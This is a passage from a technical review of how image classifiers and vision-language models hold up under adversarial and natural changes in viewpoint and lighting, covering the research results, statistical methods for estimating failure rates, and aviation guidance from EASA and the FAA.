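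The search targeted a different network from the models scored here, so none of these scores measures a model's accuracy under an attack aimed at it. A search aimed at BLIP-2 would probably find views that lower its accuracy further. The collection also seems to include the 900 objects used in viewpoint training, so Swin-B's 79.25% after that training overstates how well it would do on new objects.

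All the models in the table date from 2021 to 2023. A short search found no ImageNet-V+ results for 2026 models, and the closest recent evidence concerns other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge from pictures how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the camera view differed from the one in the example pictures, and small and medium-sized models lost the most. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of robot-control models dropped from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moved. Models are clearly still sensitive to viewpoint, but these results don't show how often a current model would mislabel an object.

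### Searching for bad lighting

The same loop can also vary the lighting. When Alcorn and colleagues tried bright, medium and dark settings, accuracy over random poses changed by only 2.29 percentage points for the median object. Accuracy was already about 3%, so it had little room to fall.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched for harmful lighting in ordinary photographs. Their Illumination Transformation Attack describes the light by three soft spots. Each has a position (x, y) in the picture, an intensity I between 0.5 and 1, and a radius r between 10 and 50 pixels, which makes 12 numbers in all. At a distance D from its centre, a spot adds brightness

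I · exp(−D² / 2r²)

For example, a spot with intensity 0.8 and radius 40 adds 0.49 at 40 pixels from its centre and 0.11 at 80 pixels. The sum of the three spots is a map of where the light should fall. IC-Light, a generative model trained to relight pictures, then redraws the photograph to match that map.

The search uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. In each of 200 rounds, it draws 20 arrangements of lights, ranks the results, and moves its distribution towards the best ones, for a total of 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. It also learns which parameters should change together, for instance that a light should get brighter as it moves left. The score rewards a low probability for the correct label and penalizes departing too far from the original picture or placing the lights too close together.

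The test used 300 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and four versions of CLIP that chose among 80 labels. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, giving the originals 3.65.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random lights | Optimised lights | Naturalness, random | Naturalness, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 2.56 | 2.11 |
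| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 2.48 | 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 2.33 | 2.15 |

Even the optimised figures are loose upper bounds. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of lights, two lights caused more errors than the three used in the main test. Searching with three lights does not cover every two-light arrangement, because the third light's intensity is at least 0.5 and it can't be switched off. The larger search space may also have been harder to explore.

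Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, used the same relighting model, IC-Light, against systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them. GPT-4o suggests two colours and a direction for each photograph, and software uses these to draw a smooth colour gradient. IC-Light treats the gradient as the light source. The search first adjusts the two colours, then the gradient's individual pixels.

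The second stage causes most of the drop in caption quality. On a standard measure of how closely captions match those written by people, BLIP-2 scored 1.330 on the original photographs. Adjusting only the colours reduced this to 1.136, adjusting only the pixels of the gradient to 0.868, and doing both to 0.811. A two-colour gradient roughly describes light that a lamp could produce. A light source with freely chosen pixels has thousands of parameters and may correspond to no real lamp, so the two lower scores are poor evidence about lighting, and the drop to 1.136 is more relevant.

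### Did only the light change?

OpenCLIP lost 26 of its 51 percentage points under random lights, before any optimisation. Most of the fall in naturalness also came at this stage, from 3.65 to 2.56, and the search then lowered it to 2.11. Odd lighting alone may confuse the classifier, or the relighting model may damage the picture whenever it redraws it.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Yang and colleagues found that IC-Light's two standard modes change the content of a picture, especially the background, so they switched to plain gradients. Liu and colleagues added their penalty partly because the generator's randomness could overexpose or underexpose a picture. A search over 4,000 versions favours those that confuse the classifier, including any in which the generator has blurred a handle or redrawn a face.

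A simple control would be to relight each photograph with a description of its own original lighting. If accuracy stayed near 97%, the relighting model would be mostly ruled out as the cause of the errors. The published results don't include this test. A better experiment would photograph each scene under one lamp at a time and search over the lamps' strengths, so that every error would be due to the light.

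The naturalness scores can't settle the matter. GPT-4o's rating combines how natural a picture looks, how physically consistent it is and how likely it is to be an attack, so a lower rating could reflect any of these. The automatic quality index that Yang and colleagues use rates the pictures they made to attack BLIP-2 as more natural than the original photographs, so it doesn't measure whether the light is plausible.

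### Would a person still recognise the object?

An error matters less if the picture no longer shows what the object is. From directly below, a pineapple may look like only a ring of leaves, and a keyboard seen edge-on looks like a thin bar. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognisable. They describe the resulting pictures as natural and recognisable to people, but their main results include no test with people. Alcorn and colleagues consider labelling an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

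Viewpoint training offers some indirect evidence that people could recognize most of these views. After the training, ViT-B/16 correctly classified 83% of the views that GMVFool chose for it, on objects it had not trained on. The range of views was the same as before, so most views in that range must contain enough information to identify the category, at least among 100 categories. A network may use clues that people would miss, but it seems unlikely that people would do much worse.

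The doubt about whether these errors reveal a weakness in the classifier is greater for lighting than for viewpoint. *Light as Deception* prompts GPT-4o for colours that "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggests dark ones such as black. If the lighting makes a cat invisible, the classifier's failure to recognise it is hardly a weakness. Neither lighting study reports whether people could still name the objects. Researchers could easily test this by showing volunteers the altered pictures with the same list of labels, then counting only the classifier's errors on pictures that most volunteers label correctly.

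### When a search finds nothing

EVA-CLIP kept 84% accuracy under the Illumination Transformation Attack, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that larger models may be somewhat more resilient. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested the same four models on the same 300 photographs with a different kind of light. The attack overlaid one half-transparent coloured triangle, covering at most about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm chose the triangle's place, size, shape and colour, with 50 candidates per generation and up to 200 generations. EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell to 36%. OpenAI's CLIP fell to 11%, lower than the 29% of the smaller OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

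This shows that the 84% figure did not measure robustness to light in general. It does not prove that the first search missed anything within its own transformation family, because the triangle belongs to a different one. The digital triangle can also be dark, which real added light could not produce, so some of these errors may be impossible with an actual lamp.

Research on pixel noise has a longer history of searches that failed to find errors in classifiers that were not robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them mainly made the loss uninformative, so standard attacks had no useful gradient to follow. They adapted their attacks to each design and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences,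 whose designers had already tried to test them with adapted attacks.

A search over viewpoints can fail in the same way. Suppose a network assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the correct label at every yaw except between 40° and 45°, where it is wrong. If the search starts around 10°, all its samples have a loss of 0, so the average of loss times offset is 0 and the mean never moves. The search finds no errors, although testing every 2° would have found some. An adapted search might use the network's raw scores before rounding, start from many viewpoints, or start from views that other networks misclassified.

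This matters for the viewpoint-trained networks because their training views and test views both came from GMVFool. ViewFool gave similar results, but it works in nearly the same way. The 59.61% for ResNet-50 may also be too high. On ImageNet-V+, ResNet-50 got only 31.28% after viewpoint training, even though those views came from a search against another network and should be easier for it than views chosen specifically for it. The comparison is not conclusive, because the objects differ between the two tests and the number of possible labels may too. Restarting the search from the ImageNet-V+ views would be an easy way to check.

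If a search draws 5,000 views uniformly at random from the range and finds no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that the classifier fails on less than about 0.06% of that range. A guided search that finds no errors in 5,000 renderings doesn't support such a claim, because it chooses each batch based on the results of the last and may sample mostly from one small part of the range. Guided search is usually better at finding errors, though, so a careful tester would run both kinds of search.

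With one parameter, a tester can also cover the range systematically. A full circle in steps of 0.01° takes 36,000 renderings and leaves only very narrow gaps. A fine grid over all six pose parameters would need too many renderings to be practical, for a search as well as for a proof.

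## Tests with real objects, cameras and light sources

When a classifier mislabels a rendered image, someone has to photograph the real object to confirm the error. Tests with photographs can also be misleading, as a dispute over stop signs showed in July 2017.

### The stop-sign dispute

An adversarial image can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but researchers had tested this mostly from close up and straight ahead. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures with three standard attacks on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a picture. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

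The main measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful digital attacks that stop working once the image is printed and photographed. For one attack it rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m, probably because the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern. The 86% is based on few signs, apparently 24 out of 28, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m.

Distance weakened some attacks, but one attack on a traffic-sign classifier produced coarser patterns that worked better from farther away. YOLO found the altered signs 70% as often as the unaltered ones at 0.5 m and only 23% as often at 1.5 m, though the 23% seems to come from comparing 2 signs with 9.

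Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, the detector misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames.

OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. Athalye's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one by 0.2% restored the correct label, "tabby cat". But Athalye also made images that kept fooling the classifier under random changes of scale, rotation and position, by including those changes in the optimisation.

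### Optimising over expected views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended this to solid objects. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, raises the average log-probability of a chosen wrong label over a distribution of views, while penalizing visible changes to the object. A standard attack raises the label's probability in only one view.

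Suppose pattern A gives the label "rifle" a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at two others, while pattern B gives it 0.6 at all three. An attack that uses only the first distance selects A. The new method selects B because its average log probability is higher, at −0.51 compared with −3.07 for A. B makes "rifle" the top label at every distance.

For a solid object, the pattern is its surface colouring, and a renderer produces the views. The distribution covered every rotation, a modest range of distances, changes in brightness, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. The team printed a turtle and a baseball, randomly picked a wrong label for each, and took 100 photographs of each object.

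| Object | Chosen wrong label | Classified as that label | Other errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The same classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The photographers walked around the objects, so the percentages don't estimate the error rate over any defined set of views. Athalye and colleagues note that their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution. But the turtle shows that an attack can survive changes of viewpoint.

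The stop-sign measurements were sound, and most of the attacks did fail when the camera moved. But none of them had been built to survive movement, so the test gave little evidence about attacks that are. This is the same mistake as testing a defence against pixel noise only with weak attacks. To their credit, Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could build an example that works from most viewpoints, though the title of their paper implied much more certainty than that question did.

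### Do the attacks work on detectors?

The turtle fooled a classifier, but a self-driving car also has to locate objects, which requires a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), two standard detectors still recognised stop signs altered by another team. That team had tested its signs on a classifier, using pictures cropped to the sign. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reversed their position and showed that three signs of their own could fool a detector. The table shows how often the detector Faster R-CNN still found a stop sign.

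| Altered sign | Pattern pasted into video | Printed sign on the road | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 frames | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly in edited video, but on the road only the third, by far the most heavily altered, made a clear difference. The comparison may understate the effect of the first two, because the ordinary sign was smaller than the altered ones (20 inches across against 30) and so harder to detect. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters and stickers on a real stop sign made a detector miss it at various distances and angles.

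### Household objects in random poses

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also put a bag over it, and that some signs blow over in the wind. Tests without an attacker may therefore be more relevant to everyday safety.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, software chose one of four rooms, one of three camera positions (from above, at 45° or from the side) and one of 50 rotations of the object. This breaks the usual link between an object and its pose and setting, such as a chair standing upright on the floor. The 50,000 photographs that passed checking show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

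On those 113, six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 scored 29%, while seven people who named the objects in the pictures scored about 95%.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera positions. But they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference. There are about 160 photographs of each kind of object on average. If a classifier had a 29% chance of getting each photograph right, whatever the setting, the best of three camera positions would still beat the worst by about 10 points on average, and the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 15. Chance adds less for objects that the classifier almost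 always gets wrong, but the published gaps are still weak evidence of how much room, rotation and camera position each contribute.

Larger models have since made most of the drop disappear. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives results for Meta's models of that name and for Google's SigLIP2:

| Model | Parameters in the image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 kinds | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
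| Perception Encoder B | 0.09 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.32 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.88 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The ObjectNet and ImageNet scores may not be directly comparable, because the models probably chose among 113 labels in one test and 1,000 in the other. Still, a rise from 29% to 88% is far too large for that to explain. Models released since April 2025 probably do at least as well. The smallest model in the table, the kind that might fit on a robot, still does clearly worse on ObjectNet. All of these scores are averages, so a model that gets 88% could fail on the same few poses every time.

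### Neighbouring video frames

Shankar, Dave and colleagues came closer to a worst-case test in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten neighbouring frames on each side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Reviewers removed any neighbour that looked noticeably different or had the wrong label. A classifier scored a point only if it classified the chosen frame and every remaining neighbour correctly.

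Across 45 classifiers, this stricter rule lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. The best models lost 14 and 8 points. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures didn't reduce the loss, so video compression is probably not the main cause.

On the first collection, a ResNet-152 trained on video frames was right on the chosen frame in 84.8% of videos, but was right on every nearby frame as well in only 70.2%. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, the second figure would be about 3%, so most errors must last for many frames. This is a problem for the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed for cars, because a vote can correct a brief error but not one that lasts as long as the vote does.

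### Views that hide an object's shape

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the camera positions where small movements matter most. They tested nine foundation models, which are large networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (its features) for use in many tasks. They measured how much each view's features differed from those of neighbouring views, and called the top 3% unstable. They then divided these into views that are merely unusual and accidental views, where the camera lines up with the object and hides its shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on.

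In real videos, CLIP correctly labelled 79% of stable views, 68% of unusual views and 48% of accidental ones. On renderings of furniture and other household goods, the correct label was among its top five for 69% of stable views but only 3% of accidental ones. The drop may be smaller in the real videos partly because the frames were sorted automatically, and the sorting also picked up frames where something blocked the object or the camera was out of focus. Some of CLIP's errors on the videos may therefore have little to do with viewpoint.

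The nine models had fairly similar lists of accidental views but very different lists of unusual ones. On average, two models' lists of unusual views shared 12% of the views that appeared on either list. Photographs that are hard for one model may therefore be a weak test of another.

Two benchmarks test a related skill, spotting spatial inconsistencies. In *Same Space or Not* (2026), CLIP models did worse than chance at picking out the one view of four that contradicts the others. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), GPT-5 Nano scored about 15%, while people scored over 80%. Neither result shows how often a model would mislabel an object.

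### Coloured light on real objects

Zhao and colleagues also tested their coloured-triangle attack physically, on everyday objects. They optimised a small patch of coloured light on an ordinary frame of each scene, then shone it onto the objects and filmed the scene for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod.

Some of the models mislabelled the objects in many frames. Models that answer questions about pictures also made mistakes, such as taking a backpack for a vase. But Zhao and colleagues give success rates only for individual examples and do not state how many scenes they filmed, so there is no overall rate. The models, from the CLIP, LLaVA and BLIP families, are also older.

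The four CLIP models ranked differently in the physical and digital tests. On edited photographs, EVA-CLIP was the strongest and OpenAI's CLIP the weakest, but under real light EVA-CLIP was among the most affected and OpenAI's CLIP among the less affected. With so few examples, the difference could be due to chance, or it could be real, since a lamp can't reproduce a dark triangle edited into a photograph.

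The objection from 2017 also applies to this tripod test. The team optimised the light for one camera position and tested it from that position, so it is not known whether the effect would persist if the camera moved slightly to the side. A comparison with a patch of light in an arbitrary place would show how much the optimisation contributed, but the team describes no such physical test.

### What rendering leaves out

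A real test includes the effects of the camera and materials, even if no one can model them well. In the 2017 drives, the detector had to be closer to printed stop signs than to real ones to detect them. Lu and colleagues attributed this partly to the real signs being more reflective, which a renderer would miss if it treated the sign as matte. Athalye and colleagues found that their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so they allowed for errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour channel.

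Sensor noise comes from random variation in the light reaching each pixel. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average varies by about 10% from one exposure to the next, while one that collects 10,000 varies by only 1%. Two photographs from a fixed camera in dim light can therefore differ noticeably, and a classifier that is barely right on one may be wrong on the other.

In the videos by Lu and colleagues from December 2017, the detector found a distant ordinary stop sign in 16 of 17 frames against trees and in 0 of 19 against the sky. Automatic exposure may explain this gap, because a bright sky can make a camera shorten its exposure, which darkens everything in front of it. But in another set of frames against the sky, the detector found the ordinary sign in 20 of 27. Exposure, time of day or something else could have made the difference, and the videos can't show which.

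### What photographs can't settle

Separating such causes would take a more controlled experiment, such as one in which a motorised mount changes only the yaw while the lamps and exposure stay fixed. Few of the tests above are nearly that controlled. ObjectNet controls the pose but not the lighting, and its photographers could match the requested rotation only to within about 20°, several times the width of the range that a typical certificate covers.

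Even with a perfect mount, a camera would leave gaps between the angles it photographs. If it turns at 30° per second and records 30 frames per second, it moves 1° between frames. It would have only a 1% chance of recording a frame between 3.00° and 3.01°, where the stop-sign classifier fails.

If the classifier mislabels even one photograph taken inside a certified range, the computed images, the pose measurement or the verifier must be wrong.

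## Estimating failure rates, and what safety authorities ask for

A classifier that labels thousands of test photographs correctly may still make errors, but the number of photographs limits how high its error rate could plausibly be. This limit holds only if the tester drew the conditions at random from the distribution expected in use, such as the poses and lighting that a car's camera records in a year.

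### Trials without a failure

Let p be the failure rate. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below α, a clean run would have been a surprise, and the tester can reject that value of p with confidence 1 − α. The largest rate that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence α is 0.05, and the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failure rate to support | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Time for the clean run at one trial a minute |
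|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 days |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 57 years |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans for 3,000 clean trials, sees a failure and then extends the test has a weaker guarantee than the table gives. If the developers retrain the network after a failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different classifier.

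Video doesn't shorten the wait much. A camera records 30 million frames in under 12 days, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Shankar and colleagues found that errors tend to last for many frames.

Simulation is faster, since a renderer that produces ten images a second can make 30 million in 35 days. But the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by up to r, the probability that the classifier gives a photograph and its rendering different labels. Putting an upper bound on r requires real photographs. If the labels agree on 3,000 random pairs, r could still be 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the target failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

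### A band 0.05° wide

Suppose a classifier is right at every yaw from −10° to 10° except in a band 0.05° wide. The band takes up 0.25% of the range, so 300 uniformly random views all miss it with probability

0.9975³⁰⁰ ≈ 47%

As with the stop-sign classifier, the tester could then correctly claim a failure rate below 1%, even though a certificate for the whole range would be false. About 1,200 random views would give a 95% chance of hitting the band, and 401 evenly spaced views would be certain to hit it, but nobody knows the width of such a band in advance.

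The 0.25% figure also holds only if every angle is equally likely. If yaw follows a bell curve with mean 0° and standard deviation 3°, a band at 0° causes errors 0.66% of the time, while the same band at 9° causes them only 0.007% of the time.

A tester who doesn't know the real distribution can still use a uniform test to bound the failure rate in service. If no condition is more than c times as likely in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most c times the tested bound. For this bell curve, c is 2.66, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.27%. With six independent parameters of this kind, c is 2.66⁶, or about 350, and the same bound becomes 35%.

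### Sampling where failures are likely

Most random trials of a good classifier are successes, which add little information. Importance sampling draws conditions from another distribution q, chosen to produce more failures. To correct for this, it counts each failure at condition κ as p(κ)/q(κ) failures, where p is now the density of conditions in service.

If the tester draws 10,000 angles from the bell curve, an average of 0.7 land in the band at 9°, compared with 25 if the tester draws them uniformly. Angles near 9° are 0.03 times as likely under the bell curve as under the uniform distribution, so each hit from the uniform draw counts as about 0.03 failures. The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.0295 / 10,000, or 0.0074%, with a typical error of about a fifth of its value. The tester would need some 340,000 views drawn from the bell curve to get the same 25 hits.

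A poor choice of q can make the estimate wrong. If there is a second band at −9° and the tester concentrates the samples around 9°, the estimate will probably settle at half the true rate, and the tester couldn't detect the mistake from the sampled results.

Multilevel splitting works in stages, using a score such as the classifier's margin. The tester draws 1,000 views, keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, and makes small random changes to those, consistent with the distribution of conditions, until there are 1,000 again. Seven stages that each keep 10% reach events with a probability of 1 in 10 million, using about 7,000 views. This works well if the margin shrinks gradually as conditions approach a failure. If the margin drops suddenly at the edge of a narrow band of conditions, the margins in the early stages don't show which views are close to failure.

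### Bayesian safety validation

Some systems report only success or failure, with no score. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method for these. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby conditions behave alike, and uses it to predict the probability of failure at conditions that nobody has tried, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round then tests three new conditions:

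1. one where the model is most uncertain, with some preference for likely conditions;
2. one on the predicted border between success and failure;
3. one drawn from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely each condition is.

At the end, the software lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two parameters and adds up the probability of the points where the model predicts failure:

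estimated failure rate = Σ p(κᵢ) ĝ(κᵢ) / Σ p(κᵢ)

Here ĝ is 1 at a predicted failure and 0 elsewhere.

On three artificial problems with known failure rates, 999 tests gave estimates within 1% of the true rate. Fitting the same model to uniformly random points gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. Accuracy also depends on how the three ways of choosing points are combined. On a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 tests, choosing only border points gave an error of 94%, probably because the search stayed with the first region it found. Choosing only uncertain points gave an error of 4.4%, not much worse than the 3.6% for all three together.

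The main application is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during an automatic landing. The network fails when it misses the runway. A flight simulator generated the images using two variables, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The angle follows a bell curve around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The distance is at most 4 nautical miles, and short distances are the most likely.

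The method found 571 failures in 999 tests. The estimated failure rate is 0.58%, much lower than the 57% of tests that failed, because the tests were chosen to find failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

Ordinary random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests, as Moss and colleagues point out. That would still have put the failure rate between about 0.2% and 1.3% at 95% confidence, with no assumption about how failures are arranged. The method's estimate of 0.58% is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on the Gaussian process being right at 250,000 grid points, most of them untested. The paper gives a confidence interval for systems that behave randomly, but not for the grid estimate used for deterministic ones. For a rate this high, 10,000 plain simulated trials might be more convincing evidence. The method is much easier to justify when failures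 are rarer or each test is expensive. The 571 failures are also useful because they show the developers where the network goes wrong.

Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution and suggest learning it from flight data. The two parameters did not include weather, time of day or roll, which the team names as possible additions. The 0.58% rate is per image, and a landing involves many images, so the chance of at least one miss during a landing could be much higher. However, a miss that lasts for one frame may do no harm.

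### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods set a limit by ranking random trials, as in the robot-arm study. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pavement.

For one picture, the software makes 8,000 randomly altered copies and records how far the network's output deviates on each. It sets the limit at the second-largest deviation, so at most one copy exceeds it, and the zero-failure argument applies with one failure allowed. If more than 0.1% of all alterations exceeded the limit, the chance of at most one in 8,000 doing so would be about 0.3% or less. With 99.7% confidence, a new random alteration therefore stays within the limit at least 99.9% of the time.

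A segmentation network has millions of outputs, and a single limit for all of them tends to be loose. Hashemi and colleagues therefore run the network on another 4,000 altered copies and treat every mixture of those outputs as expected. The conformal limit then only has to cover how far a new output falls outside the mixtures. A pixel counts as robust if its label keeps the highest score for every output in the resulting set. This took about 18 minutes per picture for street scenes of 720 × 960 pixels and a network with 12.5 million parameters.

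On another set of street scenes, two random smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of the pixels without a guarantee, depending on the settings. A simpler version of the conformal method left less than 0.1%, and this share rose only from 0.064% to 0.076% when the permitted noise grew almost fivefold. But the two kinds of method guarantee different things. Smoothing covers every alteration of the image within the radius, including the worst, but its guarantee is for the smoothed network. The conformal guarantee is for the original network and covers uniformly random alterations, which are much less harmful than optimised ones. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave guarantees for the worst distribution to future work.

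These experiments altered images with pixel noise or by darkening randomly chosen bright pixels. Neither resembles moving a camera or lamp, but the ranking argument doesn't depend on the kind of alteration, and the robot-arm study applied it to camera poses.

### What EASA asks for

The most detailed official text is a concept paper on machine learning in aviation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, as the trade magazine AIN reported in *EASA provides more guidance AI aviation* (2024). It is guidance for companies that will seek approval, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive.

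Several of its objectives concern the questions in this section. The first is that the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the one in operation. One classical bound on this gap is

√( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong, and d measures the complexity of the model family. With d at one million and 100 million training images, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA itself notes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to bounds from a separate, large test set. With 10,000 independent test images, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Like every estimate above, this holds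 for the distribution that the test images came from.

Other objectives deal with robustness. The applicant should check that the output stays stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for. The applicant should also test adverse conditions, such as EASA's examples of snow and fog, as well as inputs from outside the domain and adversarial cases. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this objective but says they are so far limited to local evaluations, which is consistent with the small ranges covered by the certificates for moving cameras. It is firmer about the conversion of a trained network to run on aircraft hardware, where it expects that engineers will probably need specific methods, such as formal ones, to check that the network has kept its properties.

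EASA therefore asks for a justified mixture of methods that relies mainly on testing. The applicant has to define the operational design domain, which can include camera pose and lighting. Durand and colleagues also treat camera movement as part of that domain.

Performance tests should cover all pairs of the domain's parameters, but this coverage rule is weaker than a certificate. If each of the six pose parameters has ten levels, there are 1,500 pairs of values and a million full combinations. A test set can include every pair and still miss an error that occurs only when three parameters take particular values.

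In 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

### Binding rules and a standard for proofs

The EU's AI Act is law, but it is far less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but doesn't require proof. It mentions adversarial examples and errors and faults in the system or its environment, but not viewpoint or lighting. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets beforehand, which are close to limits on failure rates.

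EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the part of the Act that contains both articles. It opened a three-month consultation on them in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles such as moving in small steps and starting with less critical uses to gain experience. It is a plan for developing approval methods and does not prescribe a particular proof or test for camera images. Companies already combine different kinds of evidence. For example, Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their failure estimates were supplementing conventional software assurance in the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

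ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the only one of these texts devoted to proof. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for showing that a neural network is robust. Because it is a methodology, a developer can follow it and still end up with as few certificates as the runway classifier has. The authority would then have to decide whether tests and estimated failure rates make up for the missing certificates.

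## Why robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others

Suppose 90% of a classifier's test images keep the right label when the camera turns by up to 5°, and 90% keep it when the light dims by up to half. Between 80% and 90% of the images pass both tests, depending on how many fail both. But neither test changes the camera and the light together, so the share of images that keep the right label under every combination of the two changes could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

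### A classifier that fails only in the corner

A small example shows how the share can be zero. Suppose that the classifier's margin, which is positive when the label is right, is

1.2 − yaw/5° − dimming/50%

| | No dimming | 25% dimmer | 50% dimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw 0° | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Yaw 2.5° | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Yaw 5° | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The margin is positive along the entire top row and left column, so separate certificates for yaw and dimming would both be correct. Yet the classifier fails on 32% of the combinations. If the same is true of every test image, the classifier scores 100% on each single-parameter test and 0% when both parameters vary.

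The errors occur because both changes use up the same margin, while each single test starts with a full one. A careful tester might notice that the margin is down to 0.2 at the end of each test. But that warning can also be missing. With a margin of

1 − 1.5 × (yaw/5°) × (dimming/50%)

either change alone leaves the margin at 1, and both together bring it down to −0.5. EASA's request that tests cover all pairs of parameters would expose both classifiers, provided that the chosen levels include the ends of the ranges.

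### Digits that rotate and shift

Real networks have such corners too. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on pictures rotated by up to 30° either way and shifted by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tested each picture with all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly in every combination.

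| Pictures | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
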